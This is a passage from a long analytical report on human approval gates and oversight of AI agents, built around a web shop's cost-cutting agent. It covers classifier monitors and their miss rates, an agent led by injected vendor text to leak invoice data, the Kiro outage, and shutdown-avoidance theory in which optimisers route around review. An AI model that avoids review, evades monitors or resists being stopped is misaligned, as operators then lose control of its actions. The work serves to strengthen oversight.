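He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, tie an approval to the state of the system as well. Their agent can only propose changes. A trusted controller decides whether to permit a proposal, and a gateway holds the credentials for the production system, the one that serves real customers. Option E would go like this:

1. The agent proposes replacing version 17 of the live rules with a file that has a particular hash.
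2. The shop's policy requires an administrator's approval. Once the controller has it, the controller signs a grant, which is a permission for this agent to make this exact change before a set time.
3. The agent sends the grant to the gateway with its request, and the gateway refuses if any detail differs.
4. The gateway marks the grant as used before it contacts the firewall, so a second request with the same grant fails.
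5. The firewall checks that its rules are still at version 17 and applies the change in the same operation.

In the malware example, the colleague's edit has produced version 18, so the firewall rejects the change and machine 3 stays out. This works only if the firewall can check the version and make the change in a single step. If the gateway checks the version and then sends the change, someone can edit the rules in between. He and Yu grade each action by whether the target does both together, the gateway checks just beforehand, or the software can only observe the result. The shop would have to find out which of these its firewall supports.

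If the target's reply is lost, the gateway cannot determine whether the change happened, so it records the outcome as unknown and still counts the grant as used. This is inconvenient but sensible, because an agent that repeated "remove one machine" after a lost reply could remove two. In the version He and Yu built, an expiry time controls when the gateway may send a request, but nobody can recall a request that the target has already accepted.

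In the tests, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions succeeded exactly once per permission. When 32 identical requests reached the gateway together, it made one change. It also refused requests with an altered target or altered parameters. These results are encouraging, but the tests ran on one workstation against a simulated target, with scripts standing in for the reviewer and the agent. In one test, He and Yu deliberately set a lax policy, and the gateway carried out a harmful action with a valid grant. The controller accepts human review as one kind of evidence among several, so a person signs off only where the policy requires it.

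Separate approvals can also conflict. He and Yu describe a service that has three machines and needs two of them running. Two agents each get approval to take a different machine out of service. Each approval is reasonable alone, but acting on both leaves only one machine running. KedgeFlow does not yet coordinate such approvals. To prevent this, the service itself would have to check, as part of each removal, that two machines will remain running.

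### Choices in designing a gate

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent products and found that 15 ask people to approve actions while the agent is working. It describes each approval gate by six choices. The last column gives a reasonable set of these choices for option E.

| Choice | What products and studies do | For option E |
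|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A command, a batch of commands, a plan, a file change or a wider permission | The complete new rule file |
| How finely | Each command, each use of a tool, each plan or a whole session | One approval per merge |
| What triggers the gate | Every action, a step outside a closed-off area (a sandbox), a high risk estimate, a dangerous pattern, a user's rule or the agent's own doubt | Any firewall change |
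| Which answers it offers | Yes or no, "always allow", edit first, or comment | Yes, no, or return with a comment |
| How it limits fatigue | Remembered answers, free action inside a sandbox, screening by risk, or approval of a whole plan or session | Merges arrive in one batch |
| What the reviewer sees | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, the plan, or old and new versions side by side | Connections added and removed |

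In most products, an approval prompt covers a single command and shows little more than the command itself. An administrator asked to approve "apply new-rules.txt" learns nothing about machine 3. The more detailed prompts in the survey are usually for file changes and whole plans, which is one reason to present option E as a file change.

The most common way to limit interruptions is an "always allow" button. An approval given this way has no end date and no link to the state of the system, and each click lets the agent do more without asking. Wang and colleagues found one published method, RTBAS, that combined few interruptions with strong protection. It requests approval only for risky actions, and in experiments it stopped every targeted attack while making the agent 2% less useful. None of the 21 products had adopted it.

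### Approving a plan or each step

If the agent deletes 400 rules and adds 60, and must ask before each command, the administrator faces 460 approval requests and has to judge each one without seeing the finished result. If she refuses the 200th, the firewall is left half merged, which may be worse than either the old rules or the new ones.

Approving a whole plan takes one decision and lets the reviewer see how the steps fit together. A reviewer who saw both of the earlier changes to the "reports" role in one plan would have a good chance of noticing that together they let the agent read customer records. Approving whole plans wouldn't help if the agent requested the two changes in different months.

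Plans are often vague. In ACE, a research design in the survey, a person approves or rejects an abstract plan only once. A plan to "tidy the firewall rules" could mean a harmless merge or one that admits four extra machines. Agents also change their plans when a step fails, so the approval covers something they are no longer doing. Devin, a commercial coding agent, partly deals with this by asking for approval of the plan, then of the finished code.

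For option E, the administrator should approve a plan that contains the exact new file, and the gateway should apply that file as a single change. If the agent departs from the plan, the approval should lapse. Step-by-step approval makes more sense when later steps depend on results nobody can predict, as in an investigation of a suspected break-in.

### Amazon's tiers of approval

Cloud providers now advise customers to vary approval with risk. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agents' actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run unattended, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS recommends writing the tiers as Cedar rules that a gateway enforces before the agent can act.

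AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is stricter. Agents may read data unattended, but even a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several people. Option A, resizing machines at night, is reversible and fairly low-risk, so it runs unattended under the first page but needs a reviewer about sixty times a month under this one.

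The stricter page allows standing approvals for routine operations. Each one should cover a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and people must be able to inspect and revoke it. The shop's safe-list entry for night-time resizing would qualify. AWS says no standing approval should cover every future operation of a given type. It also warns against using a language model to assign an action's risk tier if the model processes the same untrusted text as the agent, since an attacker could write text that causes the model to assign a low tier.

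AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* covers changes to the agent itself. Giving the agent more autonomy or weakening its guardrails requires approval from both a technical lead and a business owner. But changes to logging configuration are in the lowest tier and need only automated checks. That seems too lenient, because an agent's logs affect whether anyone notices it misbehaving. An operator following this guidance should move any reduction in logging to the top tier.

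### The Cost Explorer outage

Amazon has had its own dispute about approvals. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. The system was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon calls the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

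Two gates might have stopped the deletion. Amazon told the Financial Times that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. Such changes also normally needed a second person's approval. But employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers involved had not needed a second approval. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which it described as a problem of user access control, not AI autonomy. Neither account makes clear what, if anything, the engineer saw before the deletion.

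Amazon says that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any tool, or with none. The two accounts differ on AI's role, but in both of them the permissions let an engineer, and a tool working for that engineer, change a production system without involving a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is the right remedy whoever was to blame. But its argument leaves out that an agent with broad permissions can choose an action nobody has considered, whereas an engineer who types a command has at least chosen the action.

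A second incident remains in dispute. Employees told the Financial Times that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, was involved in an earlier outage. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Another Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reports that the site and app went down for nearly six hours that month. It adds that a senior executive, Dave Treadwell, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to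 make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note as listing "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". CNBC later reported, according to Fortune (2026), that the reference to AI had disappeared from the document before the meeting.

Amazon later denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. So it is unclear whether the reported sign-off rule took effect.

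If Amazon's account of the wiki is right, a senior engineer's approval might not have helped. The change probably looked sensible to anyone who relied on the same page, and a reviewer would have caught the problem only by checking how old the information was. A rule for "AI-assisted" changes also misses equally dangerous changes typed by hand, which need the same review.

### When nobody answers

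Every gate needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. In *Set Human Oversight*, the industrial software company HiveMQ explains that operators can set how long an agent waits for a reply. By default, though, its new agents don't ask for approval. For agents' actions, AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe option, typically blocking the action. For low-risk changes to the agent itself, it also allows automatic approval when time runs out.

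Silence should never count as approval for a security-relevant decision, because nobody has decided anything. Automatic approval would also let an agent with a cost target get more of its requests through by sending them at 3 a.m., and an attacker could do the same.

Waiting indefinitely is safer, but the evidence goes out of date. Monday's comparison of firewall rules may be wrong by Thursday. The shop should therefore pass an unanswered request to its second administrator and treat it as refused if she doesn't reply either. The agent can ask again with a fresh comparison. For option B, this costs the shop about 300 dollars for each day the standby copy stays, a modest price for keeping it until someone has thought about the sale.

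Refusal is harder to defend when doing nothing is dangerous, as with the expired certificate. If an intruder is using a stolen login, the shop can't wait until morning. NIST raises a similar concern about dual authorisation when public safety depends on an immediate response. The owners could approve a safe fallback beforehand, as carefully as they would any other change. For example, a program could suspend a suspicious login for an hour while it phones the administrator on call. The fallback would still need limits, because suspending the login that processes payments would close the shop.

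## How well people review what they approve

When an administrator approves the firewall merge, the gate records her name, the time and the file hash. The record is the same whether she compared every connection the new rules add or remove, or clicked "yes" while reading her email.

In both cases she has given formal sign-off, but it is informed only if more is true:

- She understands what the action will do, including how it combines with settings already in force.
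- She has time to check it.
- She can refuse, and nobody will hold the delay against her.
- She sometimes does refuse.

The record of refusals is weak evidence by itself, because an administrator who has approved 500 requests in a row may have received 500 harmless ones. The shop could test her by occasionally planting a dangerous request that the gateway would never carry out. Her catch rate is the share of dangerous requests she refuses. The owners also need her false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests she refuses, because someone who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate.

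### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, and to take over when it fails, using skills they no longer practise. An administrator who hasn't written a firewall rule in two years, because the agent writes them all, will find it harder to spot a bad one.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found the bias in experts as well as beginners. Training and instructions did not prevent it.

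Drawing on this research, Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume an ability people mostly lack. He argues that these policies can also do harm. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and when the check fails, the blame falls on the front-line employee instead of the agency or the vendor. Time is part of the problem, since overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, as Green told the Financial Times (remarks reproduced in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

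Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public would then review the agency's case. His argument concerns government decisions, and some technical approvals are easier to check. A program can list exactly which connections a firewall merge adds, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. His demand for evidence still applies equally to the shop, whose owners shouldn't count the administrator's approval as protection until they have some idea what share of bad changes the administrator catches.

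### A test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic published the largest direct test of this in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, a model that reviews actions and allows or blocks them.

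The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

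All 910 approvals would have counted as formal sign-off. If both the tester and the classifier had needed to allow each command, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone.

The testers and the classifier also missed more of the same commands than chance would suggest. If the testers had caught the classifier's 116 misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have refused about 16, but they refused only 6. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and classifiers, so a second reviewer may add less than their overall catch rate implies.

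Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

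Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers were not working on their own systems and had little to lose, so they presumably read less carefully than an administrator who gets called when the firewall fails. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a real agent's harmful proposals usually arise from the task and look reasonable. A merge that admits four extra machines is much harder to spot than a command to delete everything. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

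It also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People did much better in a smaller study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action themselves blocked about 6 percentage points more of those 7 than an automated reviewer did, a difference that could easily be chance. The conditions were very different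 from those of a coder, who may have to review 50 shell commands in an afternoon. Participants saw only 18 actions, which were everyday ones such as sending a message or spending money, described by their consequences.

### Approving commands and approving plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be right, but most prompts are for safe commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because they may also reject a plan over a design preference, such as where a button goes.

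The difference still suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a command. A plan describes a result in words they can disagree with, whereas a command often doesn't make its result clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. One example is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains, so users can't give informed sign-off from the prompt alone, however carefully they read it.

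Software that infers what a person wants from past approvals will therefore sometimes get it wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Refusals can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent continue with another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary they had tried to set. A gate should record what the person refused and why, and hold later requests that would have the same effect.

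### Showing the reviewer what will happen

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a better prompt helps. In its leading example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but malicious text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

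They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each one of four screens. Everyone made 12 decisions, on six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
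| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the reviewer reads on the last screen that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The statement links to the recorded events behind it, but the reviewer has to decide whether sending the rows would break the instructions.

Most of the improvement came from adding information rather than rearranging it. The adjusted difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The combined statement probably helps, but 80 people weren't enough to settle it. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. It may therefore not help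 in cases like the shop's "reports" role, where two sensible approvals months apart together open the customer database.

Even with the plainest screen, people refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. But half of the requests in this study were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay suspicious. An administrator whose last 200 requests were harmless has less reason to be, so the ranking of the screens is more useful than the refusal rates.

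The statement of the combined effect also has to be right. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files derive from which, without relying on the agent's account, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who has learned to trust the monitor's statements would be unlikely to look for the 13 it missed.

For option E, the administrator's screen should therefore show the owners' original instruction and a sentence, written by a program that the agent can't edit, such as "machines 3, 4, 5 and 6 will be able to reach the customer database".

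### How Claude Code's classifier decides

In auto mode, tools that only read data run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project. Most other actions that the user's rules don't settle go to the classifier, which Anthropic built in two stages:

1. A fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
2. If the filter flags the action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it answers.

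In results published in March 2026, Anthropic reported that the first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, or about 850. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%, or about 40, but increased the number of dangerous actions missed. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The first stage missed 6.6% of these and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full process missed 5.7%.

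The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user approved something earlier. It leaves out tool output because a web page or file may contain text written by an attacker. In tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. When the user's messages were also left out, the classifier missed the fewest unauthorised actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

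This is a sensible defence against persuasion, but it removes evidence that option E needs. The live firewall rules the agent reads are tool output, while the new rules it writes are an action, so the classifier gets only the new rules and can't calculate which machines gain access. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing context, such as whether a code repository is public. The shop would likewise have to supply its list of added connections.

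In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code. At the shop, it could take "cut the bill" as consent to shorter logs. This is an awkward weakness in a substitute for sign-off, because a gate exists to establish whether a person agreed to the particular action. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

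Apollo Research later spent two weeks attacking the classifier with artificial examples. Its miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic changed the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over the approvals.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and wrote in its March article that the classifier can't simply replace careful human review there. Options B to F are changes of this kind. The review needs to be careful, since the testers' way of reviewing would have added almost nothing.

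### Whether an automated approval counts as sign-off

One argument for counting the classifier's decision as human sign-off is that people write the rules. Claude Code's default rules block attempts to disable logging. An owner who adds "never shorten the audit logs" has already decided about option C, and the classifier only applies her decision. It works as well at 3 a.m. as at noon. The shop accepts something similar when it lets the agent resize machines at night under a safe-list entry. If the alternative is an administrator who approves everything, requiring a person's approval only adds a name to the record.

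But a language model has to interpret its rules, which don't have the fixed meaning of a safe-list entry. The owner who wrote them never considered whether "cut the bill" covers a particular merge, so the model decides. According to the evidence from March, it sometimes decides wrongly.

People may not have decided much in advance either. In one part of Yan's study, participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions until the action came up. This group faced 245 actions that went beyond the user's request, and 148 went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked. The group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action individually.

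Responsibility is another reason to want a person to sign off. The owners can ask an administrator why she approved a merge, and she may remember a detail that nobody wrote down. If a classifier approved it, they can question whoever configured the classifier, but that person never saw the merge. Green's warning limits this argument, because an approver who lacked the evidence or time to check the merge is only someone to blame.

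An AI reviewer may also not be independent of the agent it reviews. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language-model evaluators can favour outputs like their own. In March, Claude Code's classifier ran on a Claude model and judged the actions of other Claude models. Hiding the agent's explanations removes one source of influence, but not a misconception that both models learned in training. A human reviewer brings different experience, but the testers' results show that people and classifiers can also miss the same things.

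Sign-off has to come from a named person, so an automated approval doesn't count, however accurate it is. The classifier works better as a filter that can refuse actions without involving anyone. Used this way, it would have stopped 89% of the planted commands. A security-relevant action that passes the filter should still go to a person.

An administrator who reviews the classifier's decisions is worth having only if she catches what it misses. Catching half of its 116 misses would have raised the total caught from 89% to about 94.5%. She is less likely to catch them if her screen shows "passed automated review", because that encourages automation bias. She should make her own decision before she sees the classifier's.

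### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

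These requirements come close to informed sign-off, but they don't set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect a duty to enable awareness to be hard to enforce. For example, if the number of prompts caused the testers' fall from 17% to 5%, knowing about automation bias would not have reduced that number. At the shop, the owners control the queue and the deadlines, not the company that sells the agent.

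The Act assigns oversight to "natural persons", so an operator probably couldn't satisfy Article 14 with an automated reviewer alone. But the article doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include some systems in critical infrastructure. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

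Many optimisers will never come under Article 14, which applies to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component, but the amended Act excludes from that category systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and service efficiency. The exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health and safety, so a controller that could hurt people isn't excluded just because it is called an efficiency tool. A leaked customer list or a missing audit log would not normally endanger health and safety. The shop's cost agent therefore probably falls outside Article 14, and its owners will have to require informed sign-off themselves.

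## Whether an optimiser will accept being stopped

When the web shop's owners require informed sign-off, they also change what each option is worth to the agent. Removing the standby copy saves 9,000 dollars a month. If the administrator approves only half of such requests, proposing the removal saves 4,500 dollars on average, and less if she takes a week to answer. If another change saves 5,000 dollars and needs no approval, a system trained to save as much as possible may come to favour it, even though nobody trained the system to avoid supervision.

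*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot with the same problem. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which its owners consider more important. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Counting only those rewards, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. That is only a nuisance, but a robot that could disable its shutdown button would also get more reward by doing so.

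### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, coined the phrase "nearest unblocked strategy" for a related problem. If designers forbid an optimiser's best plan, the optimiser moves to the best plan that the ban doesn't cover. That plan is often very similar and does much the same harm.

Suppose the shop's owners require approval for removing the standby copy but let the agent resize any machine. The agent could shrink the standby to the smallest size available and still save most of the 9,000 dollars. The copy would still exist, but it couldn't handle the shop's traffic if the main system failed. If the owners then set a minimum size, the agent could save money by updating the copy once a month instead of every minute. Each new rule blocks one plan, but the agent still has a reason to find another way to cut spending on the standby.

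*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that fixing problems as they appear also assumes that somebody will notice the bad behaviour, that the designers can find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and that they can switch the agent off and replace it before it does serious damage.

The argument is much weaker for a trained controller with five possible actions, or for an agent confined to a short list of safe changes. For example, an agent that can only resize the web servers at night can't change the standby.

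### The off-switch game

An agent would have less reason to avoid review if a person's refusal helped it towards its own goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when it would in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a robot's goal is to benefit a person, but it doesn't know how much the action it is considering would help or harm them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

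Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a perfect reviewer | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Ask a reviewer who allows all good actions and catches 13.6% of bad ones | 10 | −13.0 | 3.1 |
| Ask the same reviewer when asking costs 1 | 9 | −14.0 | 2.1 |

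Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with a perfect reviewer never does worse by asking than by acting alone. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because a refusal would save it from doing something bad by its own standard.

The figure of 13.6% is the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers. A reviewer that careless still makes asking slightly worthwhile, but only if it costs almost nothing. In this example, asking improves on acting alone by

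4.5 × catch rate − 7 × false alarm rate − cost of asking

If asking the reviewer carries a penalty of 1 and she never raises a false alarm, she has to catch more than 22% of bad actions before the robot gains by asking. If she catches 13.6% and has a false alarm rate of 9%, the robot loses by asking even without the penalty. Careless review therefore lets bad actions through and also weakens the robot's reason to ask.

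Review also helps less when the robot is more confident. If it puts the chance of a bad action at 3% instead of 30%, even a perfect reviewer improves the average by only 0.45, which doesn't offset a loss of 1. Designers could make the robot less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

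The shop's agent doesn't fit the model, because its target is a lower bill. Option C cuts the bill by 4,000 dollars whether or not the owners approve of it, so a refusal is a loss by that measure. The same is true of a trained controller with a fixed reward formula. A language-model agent usually has some idea of what its users want beyond the target, but it isn't guaranteed to treat a refusal as useful information. The theorem is a reason to build a different kind of agent, but it doesn't show that either of these existing kinds will accept being stopped.

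### What the reviewer doesn't know

Even an agent that shares its user's goals can do better by sometimes not asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an assistant that helps someone delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

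| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore skips the review half the time, even though the user reasons perfectly.

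The problem arises because the user can't see which code the assistant has. If it could tell her, she could make every decision herself and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. But giving the human only somewhat more information, or adding a limited way to communicate, can mean that the assistant asks less often under the best policy. This is another reason to show the shop's administrator every connection that a firewall merge would add, not just a short summary.

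They still assume in their model that asking carries no penalty. They credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original game's main results depend on this assumption. The last row of the earlier table shows how easily a penalty for asking can reverse those results.

### Agents that don't trust the answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) challenges two more assumptions. One is that agents always value information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but his theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent designed to guard against the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too demanding for real computers in general, so a realistic agent shouldn't be certain that it will update correctly.

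The other assumption is that the human's answer reveals what she really wants. In Neth's example, the assistant Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 on average if her answers are always right, but each percentage point of error lowers that by 0.41. Once her answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. Unless Alice's answers are always right, an agent that is confident enough will have the same reason not to ask.

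Rob could also hear Alice's answer and ignore it. An approval gate prevents this if a separate gateway holds the login, because the agent can't use that gateway to make a change that was refused. The agent's only other option is to find a change that doesn't pass through the gate.

Neth agrees that it can be sensible for an agent with reasonable starting beliefs to overrule a reviewer who is often wrong. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't need to describe human preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the agent's starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth also notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, obviously corresponds to the decision rules in models like the off-switch game. His criticism therefore removes the guarantee of deference,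 but we can't use it to predict how a particular language-model agent will behave.

### Compensation for being stopped

Another approach, called utility indifference, is meant to ensure that an agent loses nothing by being stopped. Armstrong proposed giving an agent a compensating reward when someone intervenes, and in 2015 Soares and colleagues applied the idea to agents that people might want to shut down. At the shop, the agent would receive 9,000 points for removing the standby copy and the same number if the administrator refused, so it would gain nothing by avoiding her.

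According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares and colleagues achieved was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent would also have nothing to gain by keeping the gate working. If deleting the gate's software saved the shop's agent one dollar of storage, that would be enough reason for the agent to delete it.

The compensation also has to be exactly right. At 8,900 points the agent still does better by avoiding review, and at 9,100 it does better by proposing changes that it expects the administrator to refuse. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that this difficulty is widespread. Agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they lose something by doing so.

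A compensated agent also has no reason to treat a refusal as a sign that the proposal was bad. Designers could try the scheme when training a controller, because training uses a score they can adjust. A language-model agent told to cut the bill has no such score while it works. Telling it that refusals count as savings would only add an instruction to its prompt.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

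Orseau and Armstrong offer a more practical method, which concerns how a trained controller learns. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the controller's own behaviour instead of a feature of its surroundings. A controller is safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this point. Both estimate the long-term value of each action in each state. After each step they move the estimate towards a new figure:

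Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

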